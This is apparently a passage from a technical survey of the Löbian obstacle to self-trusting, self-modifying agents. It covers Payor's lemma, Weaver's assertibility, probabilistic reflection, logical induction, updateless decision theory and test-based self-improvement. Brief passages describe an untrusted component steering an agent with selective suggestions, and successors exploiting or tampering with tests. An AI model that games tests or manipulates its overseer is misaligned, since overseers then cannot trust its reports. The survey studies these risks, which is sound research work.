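As *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes, the proof of Payor's Lemma does not need a self-referential sentence either. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* weakens the requirements further by replacing D2 with the first of the 1939 conditions, the rule that T ⊢ φ→ψ gives T ⊢ □φ→□ψ. The lemma therefore holds for Arai's Rosser predicate with D2, and because the weaker rule is enough, it may also hold for probabilistic belief.

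Critch reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it will cooperate if it proves that it will. The assumption is that the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy. Agents can make this true by adopting it as their policy, and the lemma then guarantees that they cooperate. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proves this for three agents that may use different extensions of PA. The proof takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

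The lemma does not give a parent trust in proofs it has not seen. Line 2 is an instance of the soundness schema, but two lines later T has proved x itself. *Comparing Payor & Löb* accordingly describes both results as conditions for belief. The assumption is also much harder to arrange for a successor than for a group, which can decide to cooperate. A1 can't make "every act of A0 achieves G" true by adopting a policy, because its truth depends on what the acts do to the registers.

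### Arithmetic without total multiplication

The logician Dan Willard weakened the arithmetic rather than replacing the provability predicate as Rosser did. In 2001 he described theories that can include their own consistency as an axiom without becoming inconsistent. These theories use subtraction and division as basic operations in place of addition and multiplication, and they cannot prove that multiplication is total, meaning that every pair of numbers has a product.

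This matters because proofs are coded as numbers. Under the usual codings, when two proofs are written one after the other, the code of the result is at least roughly the product of their codes. The argument for D2 joins two proofs in this way, so a theory that cannot prove that products exist cannot prove in general that the joined proof exists. The argument for D3 needs even larger numbers.

Willard's theories verify that no proof in a restricted format, which does not allow intermediate lemmas, leads to a contradiction. Versions that also drop the totality of addition can verify this for ordinary proofs. The theories prove only an approximation to their full soundness schema. Their weakness is a serious drawback for an agent that has to reason about programs, since the agent could not prove that a program for squaring numbers always produces an output.

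Yudkowsky and Herreshoff expected such theories to allow less trust with each generation of agents. A likely reason is the size of the proofs involved. Suppose A0 has proved that every number has some checkable property, and A1 wants to rely on this result. A1 can argue that a counterexample, combined with A0's proof, would give a proof of a contradiction, which consistency rules out. But that proof would be larger than A0's, and A1 must first know that a number that large exists. A1 can therefore rely only on proofs well below the largest size it knows to exist. If A0's trust in its own successor must fit within that limit, the permitted size falls again with each generation.

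### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver adds a second predicate alongside provability. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, whether or not that justification is a proof in some particular formal system. Write ■φ for "φ is assertible", and keep □φ for provability. Weaver's central rule is

φ → ■φ,

on the grounds that anyone who has a proof of φ can recognise it as one. The corresponding implication fails for provability. Weaver leaves out the converse, ■φ → φ, because it would vouch for all justifications at once, including any that depend on it.

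The new predicate ■ still satisfies all three derivability conditions. The rule φ → ■φ gives D1 and D3, and D2 is one of Weaver's other axioms. Löb's theorem therefore applies to ■ as well, so the system cannot prove ■φ → φ unless it proves φ.

Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded middle, that either φ or ¬φ holds, for sentences that contain ■. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬■L. If L held, the central rule would give ■L, which contradicts L, so ¬L holds. The rule then gives ■¬L. With excluded middle, either ■L or ¬■L would hold. We have just refuted L, which is equivalent to ¬■L, so ■L would hold. Both L and ¬L would then be assertible, and so would ⊥. In intuitionistic logic, which does not assume excluded middle, the inference to ■L fails. Weaver argues that the restriction is reasonable because justifications can refer to one another in circles that leave it unsettled whether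 any of them is valid.

The theory S■ consists of PA or a stronger theory S, together with ■, Weaver's rules for it, and an axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. S■ can show line by line that everything in a proof is assertible, because the axioms are assertible and each inference preserves assertibility. It therefore proves, as a single statement covering all sentences φ, that □φ → ■φ, where □ is provability in S■ itself. S■ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. The proof uses Weaver's argument that S■ can prove "for every g, it is provable that g is not the code of a contradiction", and a rule that moves "for every g" inside ■. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because S■ proves ■(S■ is consistent) and not the consistency statement itself.

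The axioms of S■ can be interpreted so that every sentence is assertible, and these theorems would mean little if S■ proved that every sentence is. Weaver therefore proves that if S is sound, S■ proves no false sentence of arithmetic. It also doesn't prove that such a sentence is assertible, that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. Assuming only that S is consistent is not enough, because if S is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", S■ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

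Weaver applies this to action by adding the box rule, under which an agent that may perform an act given φ may also perform it given ■φ. Suppose an assistant reports that it has proved φ in S■, and φ is the condition on which the agent may act. The agent infers □φ, then ■φ, and acts without checking the proof. The rule also covers an agent that knows only that either φ is true or φ is provable, since each of these implies ■φ.

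A successor that acts on its own is harder to handle. An assistant reports on a sentence that the agent has already accepted as grounds for acting, and the agent still makes the decision. With a successor, A1 has to vouch in advance for every judgement that A0 might make. From b → □(b → G), A1 gets b → ■(b → G), and since b → ■b, it gets

b → ■G.

It needs b → G but has no rule for removing the ■. The box rule does not help, because it would require ■(b → G), and an implication cannot simply move inside ■.

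Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine would mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A designer could also relax the criterion so that A1 may build A0 if it proves b → ■G. But if A0 used the same relaxed criterion, its proofs would establish only b → ■G, and A1 would prove only b → ■■G. Each agent's criterion would therefore have to allow one more ■ than its successor's.

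To let this continue indefinitely, Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with κₙ = κₙ₊₁ + 1 for every n. The first agent may act on a proof that its act makes G assertible κ₁ times over, the second needs a proof for κ₂ times, and so on, with every agent using the same formal system. Any finite set of these equations can be solved in the natural numbers, but the full set cannot, because the values would have to decrease forever. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and says that a nonstandard solution of this kind is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes.

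Weaver assumes that the earlier theorems still hold in the system with these constants. That is a substantial assumption for the theorem about false sentences, because the axiom stating that all the others are assertible now covers infinitely many equations that ordinary numbers cannot satisfy together. The criterion also appears to allow the procrastination paradox. A1 has to know that its successor will act in some way, but building another successor counts as acting, so a line of agents might pass the task along forever. *Working through a small tiling result* also requires less than a direct safety proof. Its program accepts a copy of itself by proving that later successors will come with safety proofs.

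### Logics of knowledge and belief

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) starts from logics that philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents. Kφ means that the agent knows φ, and Bφ means that it believes φ. The standard logics have counterparts of all three derivability conditions. An agent knows or believes every theorem (D1), draws the consequences of what it knows or believes (D2), and knows that it knows, or believes that it believes (D3). They also include the truth axiom Kφ → φ, or an axiom that the agent does not believe contradictions. If the agent can consider sentences that refer to its own knowledge or beliefs, Löb's theorem leads to inconsistency.

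Ahrenbach gives up D3 for both operators. The two proposed logics also leave out the axiom that an agent knows what it does not know, because D3 would follow from it in the presence of the truth axiom. They keep D1, D2, the truth axiom for knowledge and the consistency of belief, and add that knowledge implies belief. They differ in one further axiom:

- In the stronger logic, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ.
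- In the weaker logic, an agent that believes φ does not know that it fails to know φ.

Ahrenbach proves that each logic is sound and complete for a suitable class of possible-worlds models, and gives models in which D3 and Löb's theorem fail for belief. In one of them, the only world the agent considers possible is one where p is false and the agent would not believe p. The conditional "if I believe p, then p" holds trivially in that world, so the agent believes it without believing p. The proofs that the logics are "Löb-safe" show only that one of the ingredients of Löb's theorem is missing, not that the logics remain consistent once self-referential sentences are added.

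Ahrenbach's logics do not avoid contradiction for knowledge. Let N now be equivalent to ¬KN, "the agent does not know this sentence". The truth axiom gives KN → N, and D1 holds for K, so the argument at the start of this section produces a contradiction without using D3. Ahrenbach cannot exclude N to avoid this, having rejected that defence of the standard logics on the grounds that people can reason about such sentences. The argument does not apply to belief, because the logics have no truth axiom for it.

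This leaves A1 without grounds for approving a successor. Ahrenbach does not model a successor, but we can add one, A0, that performs b only if it knows b → G. The truth axiom would then let A1 make the inference it needs, from "A0 knows b → G" to b → G, but that axiom also leads to the contradiction. If A0 acts on belief instead, this argument no longer produces a contradiction, but A1 cannot infer that what A0 believes is true.

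## Replacing proof with probability and evidence

Every predicate considered so far either holds of a sentence or does not. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried degrees of belief instead. They began from Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains why they disliked the usual responses. One response defines truth for a language only in a stronger language. Another lets some sentences be neither true nor false, but then many harmless sentences about the language lose their truth values along with the paradoxical ones. But a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences, and most assertions need probabilities anyway.

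### A probability function that describes itself

Let P assign a number from 0 to 1 to every sentence of a language that has a symbol for P itself. P must be coherent, which means that logical truths get 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) is always the sum of P(φ and ψ) and P(φ and not ψ). The reflection principle connects the values of P with the probabilities of sentences about those values. For all rational numbers a and b,

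if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates the principle with the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%".

- If P(W) were below 30%, the reflection principle would make P certain of this. But this is just what W states, so P(W) would be 100%.
- If P(W) were above 30%, P would be certain of that, and so certain that W is false. P(W) would then be 0.

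So P(W) is exactly 30%. P assigns probability 1 to this value lying between 29.99% and 30.01%, or within any narrower interval around 30%. It assigns probability 30% to the value being below 30% and 70% to it not being below 30%. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, P would assign probability 1 to P(W) being exactly 30%, and therefore to W being false, and the contradiction would return.

Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that such a P exists, but the proof gives no way to compute it. According to the announcement, the Löbian obstacle remains open until someone finds a computable version and works through how an agent would use it.

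### Löb's proof with a margin of error

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. Write □ₐφ for "φ has probability at least 1−a", and let T ⊢ φ now mean that the probabilistic system assigns φ probability 1. Armstrong's versions of the derivability conditions, for all positive a, e and s, are:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □ₐφ.
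- **D2.** T ⊢ □ₐ(φ→ψ) → (□ₑφ → □ₐ₊ₑψ).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □ₐφ → □ₛ□ₐ₊ₑφ.

In D2, the errors of the two premises add up. D3 adds a new error, e, which can be as small as we like but never zero.

Christiano's P shows where this error comes from. If P(φ) is above 1−a−e, then by two applications of the reflection principle, P assigns probability 1 to the right-hand side of D3. Otherwise P(φ) is below 1−a, so P assigns probability 0 to the left-hand side. With e = 0, neither case would cover a sentence whose probability is exactly 1−a, such as W when a is 0.7.

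We can now repeat the proof of Löb's theorem with specific probabilities. Suppose that T ⊢ □ₐφ → φ with a = 0.2, so T proves that φ is true if φ has probability at least 80%. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ (M → φ), where M is the sentence "L has probability at least 90%".

1. T ⊢ L → (M → φ). Diagonal lemma.
2. T ⊢ P(L → (M → φ)) ≥ 99%. From line 1 by **D1**.
3. T ⊢ P(L) ≥ 91% → P(M → φ) ≥ 90%. From line 2 by **D2**.
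4. T ⊢ P(L) ≥ 91% → P(M) ≥ 99%. This is **D3** with an added error of one percentage point.
5. T ⊢ P(L) ≥ 91% → P(φ) ≥ 89%. From lines 3 and 4 by **D2**.
6. T ⊢ P(L) ≥ 91% → φ. From line 5 and the assumption.

The next step in the original proof is T ⊢ L. That step fails here because L states that φ holds if P(L) is at least 90%, and line 6 covers only probabilities of 91% and above. A smaller error in line 4 would narrow this gap but not close it. If the error could be zero, lines 3 to 6 would work with 90% in place of 91%, and T ⊢ φ would follow as before.

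This shows only that one proof fails, but Armstrong also gives a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose T ⊢ ¬F. By D1, T proves that ¬F has a probability of at least 99%. If T also proves that the probabilities of F and ¬F sum to 1, it proves that F has a probability of at most 1%. T therefore refutes "F has probability at least 90%", so T ⊢ □ₐF → F holds trivially for a = 0.1. The same argument works for every a below 1. Löb's theorem would then require T ⊢ F, which is false. The counterexample doesn't work for ordinary provability, because a consistent theory that refutes F still cannot prove that F has no proof.

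### Trust in one statement at a time

The counterexample gives the system □ₐφ → φ for sentences that the system has already refuted, much as Rosser's predicate does. A parent needs this implication for sentences it has not settled, and the system cannot be certain of the implication for all of them. Let N be equivalent to "N has probability below 1−a". The argument that uses only D1 then applies to □ₐ and rules out T ⊢ □ₐN → N.

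A weaker kind of trust follows from the reflection principle. If P(φ) is below 1−a, then □ₐφ has probability 0, so □ₐφ → φ has probability 1. If P(φ) is at least 1−a, the implication is at least as probable as φ. Either way, the implication has probability at least 1−a. For a = 0.01, every instance, including the one for N, has probability at least 0.99.

This improves on a theory that can prove an instance only by proving φ. But A1 needs to trust whatever A0 does, without knowing in advance which instance will matter. Suppose A0 uses the same P and has a thousand possible acts, and A1 is 99.9% confident in the trust statement for each. The chance that at least one of these statements fails could still be as high as 100%, because the thousand risks of 0.1% add up if no two statements can fail together.

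A single general statement would avoid this problem, but *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that one natural candidate is unavailable. The candidate is the reflection principle stated inside the language, for all sentences and all bounds at once. No coherent P that satisfies the original principle can assign positive probability to this statement together with P's own coherence. This defeated a plan to build up trust by repeatedly conditioning on such a statement, because conditioning requires a positive probability. A weaker general statement might still work.

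The procrastination paradox, in which an agent forever leaves a button for its later self to press, also arises in probabilistic systems. Fallenstein and Soares report that Fallenstein found it in Christiano's system in almost the same form as in proof-based systems. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a simpler version using reflective oracles, devices that answer questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Each agent in an endless line must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and otherwise may choose whether to press it.

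At every stage, the oracle must assign probability 1 to the button being pressed then or later. If this probability were below 1 for agent 5 onwards, it would also be below 1 for agent 6 onwards, so agent 5 would have to press, making the first probability 1. Every agent is therefore free to wait, and they can all do so without inconsistency. Requiring P to be coherent does not prevent this, because a coherent P can assign probability 1 to a press happening at some step while assigning probability 0 to each particular step. Fallenstein suggested restricting goals so that sufficiently late actions make little difference. That would exclude an agent that does not care *when* the button is pressed.

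### Bad suggestions and unexplored acts

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper uses a coin to show another difficulty with approving successors by probability. A0 performs any act whose expected payoff is at least $20. One act pays $50 or $10, depending on a fair coin that A0 has not seen, so A0 expects $30. But A0 considers the act only when an untrusted component suggests it. This component has access to the result of the coin flip and suggests the act only when the payoff is $10. A0 accepts every suggestion and gets $10 each time.

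A0's calculation is correct for the information it used. But A1 would be wrong to infer from "A0 acts only when A0 expects at least $20" that A0's acts pay at least $20 on average. Proof does not have this weakness, because a valid proof that an act pays at least $20 holds no matter who suggested the act or why.

A0 could instead calculate that the expected payoff *given that the component made the suggestion* is $10, and refuse. But it would then need a good model of the component. Probabilistic approval therefore loses a convenient feature of the proof-based design, in which the component that checks acts can be much less intelligent than the one that searches for them and doesn't need to model its goals.

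A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found that an agent can also undervalue an act because the agent never performs it. Let G be equivalent to "G has probability below 10%", so P(G) is 10%. Act A pays $10 if G is false and nothing otherwise. Act B always pays $5. A should be worth about $9, but there seems to be a P that satisfies the reflection principle and makes the agent certain it will choose B, with the probability of G given A above one half. The agent then values A at less than $5 and chooses B, which confirms the prediction. Since the agent gives A a probability of practically zero, the principle barely constrains what the agent expects A to lead to.

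### Logical induction

Christiano's P cannot be computed, so no actual agent could use it. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it runs. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets these prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

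This replaces a stricter standard from probability theory, under which no set of bets that an agent would accept can guarantee it a loss. Demski and colleagues explain that the stricter standard assumes a bookmaker who knows all the logical consequences of the agent's beliefs, and that no agent with limited computing time can meet it. Logical induction requires only that such bets not be easy to find.

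The self-trust theorem for logical induction concerns the probabilities the algorithm assigns given information about its own later probabilities. Suppose it computes the probability of φ today, on the assumption that in a year it will give φ more than 90%. In the limit, the result will be at least about 90%. The theorem covers any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can list. The coin example lacked the condition about the later probability. The later algorithm has everything the earlier one had, plus more time to compute, whereas A0 did not have the component's information.

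Tiling did not follow directly, partly because the theorem is about beliefs and an agent has to choose acts. The agent learns the results only of acts it performs, so it may never correct a false belief about a rewrite it never tries. The guarantee also holds only in the limit and doesn't specify when the errors become small. For a long line of successors, an agent needs to trust every step, and small errors at each can add up. There is a tiling proof for logical inductors, but it covers only a fixed number of future steps. Under a strong assumption about how well the agent judges situations it did not choose, the proof shows that the agent comes to prefer its own choices to those of any efficient program that does not depend on the agent's future probabilities. The proof does not cover the successors that matter most, those whose choices the parent cannot work out in advance.

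### Updateless agents

Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They change the question slightly by counting an agent as trusting its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai in 2009, which recommends the act one would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and an agent following most decision theories would refuse. Before the toss, however, a commitment to pay was worth $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays. An agent that already acts the way it would have wanted to commit to acting has less reason to rewrite its own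 code to force that behaviour.

UDT 1.1, the later of Dai's two versions, chooses a complete policy, which specifies an act for every possible observation. The tiling theorem for it assumes *policy fairness*, meaning that the expected utility of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For example, an agent may lose utility for walking east, but not for running on a particular kind of chip. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that behaves identically without it. Fairness makes the two equally good, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in one large computation. It has no later decisions to trust, so the Vingean principle that a parent should not have to foresee its successor's acts plays no role.

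UDT 1.0, the earlier version, chooses one act at a time, which can cause coordination problems. Suppose an agent chooses a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red too and get only $5. It would then gain by rewriting itself to choose green both times.

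Their second theorem excludes such cases by assuming *policy coordination*, which means that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its acts must also look at least as good when considered separately. With fairness, this implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They openly acknowledge that this result is weak, calling its premise a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

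The third theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision rule. A self-modification may now change only one response to one other observation, and it may not force further modifications. The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, but not which act that will be. The proof compares forcing a response with leaving the later choice open:

- By a finer-grained fairness assumption, forcing a response is worth the same as having the later self choose that response anyway.
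- No forced response is better than the best available one.
- The agent expects its later self's choice to be worth at least as much as the best response. This uses two more assumptions, one about coordination and one that the authors call faith in joint argmax ("argmax" is the option with the highest value).

Forcing the response therefore gains nothing. This partly respects the Vingean principle, since the agent does not have to predict the later act. But the agent must know, or overestimate, how valuable that act will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and call it almost a violation of the principle.

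They have other reservations. The agent has to calculate expectations about its own expectations, which raises the problem of self-reference that Christiano's framework addressed, but that framework is not computable. Logical induction is computable, but its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, so commitments based on them may be foolish. It has also assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is longer than any sentence it has assigned one to. It therefore cannot assign a probability to its complete state of belief, which an updateless agent would need to treat as an observation. They sketch possible repairs but have no tiling theorem for the repaired approach, and they describe their existing theorems as mathematical sketches.

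The results also cover less than the original problem. An agent that has no reason to change itself may still be unable to recognise a better successor, and an agent that "does not strictly prefer" to change itself may still make any change it considers equally good. The expected utilities all come from the agent's own probabilities, so the theorems do not show that leaving the agent unmodified is safe.

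### Approval by test results

Some self-modifying programs of 2025 and 2026 accept changes on the basis of tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), named after Schmidhuber's proof-based design, is a coding agent that edits its own code, tries the new versions on programming tasks and keeps working versions as starting points for further changes. The Löbian obstacle does not stop such a program, because it never has to prove that its successor reasons soundly. If the test tasks are a random sample of those the successor will meet later, about 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. But if a failure can be catastrophic, that rate is too high for a long line of rewrites, which was Yudkowsky's argument for requiring proof. For a thousand rewrites to have a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, each could carry a risk of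 only about one in 20,000, and supporting that figure would take some 60,000 clean tests per rewrite. Even these figures assume that the successor behaves the same way outside the tests and cannot tamper with them. Choosing the highest scorer from many candidates also favours those that were lucky or that exploit flaws in the tests. And solving programming tasks well does not show that a successor will choose its own successors well, which tiling was meant to ensure.
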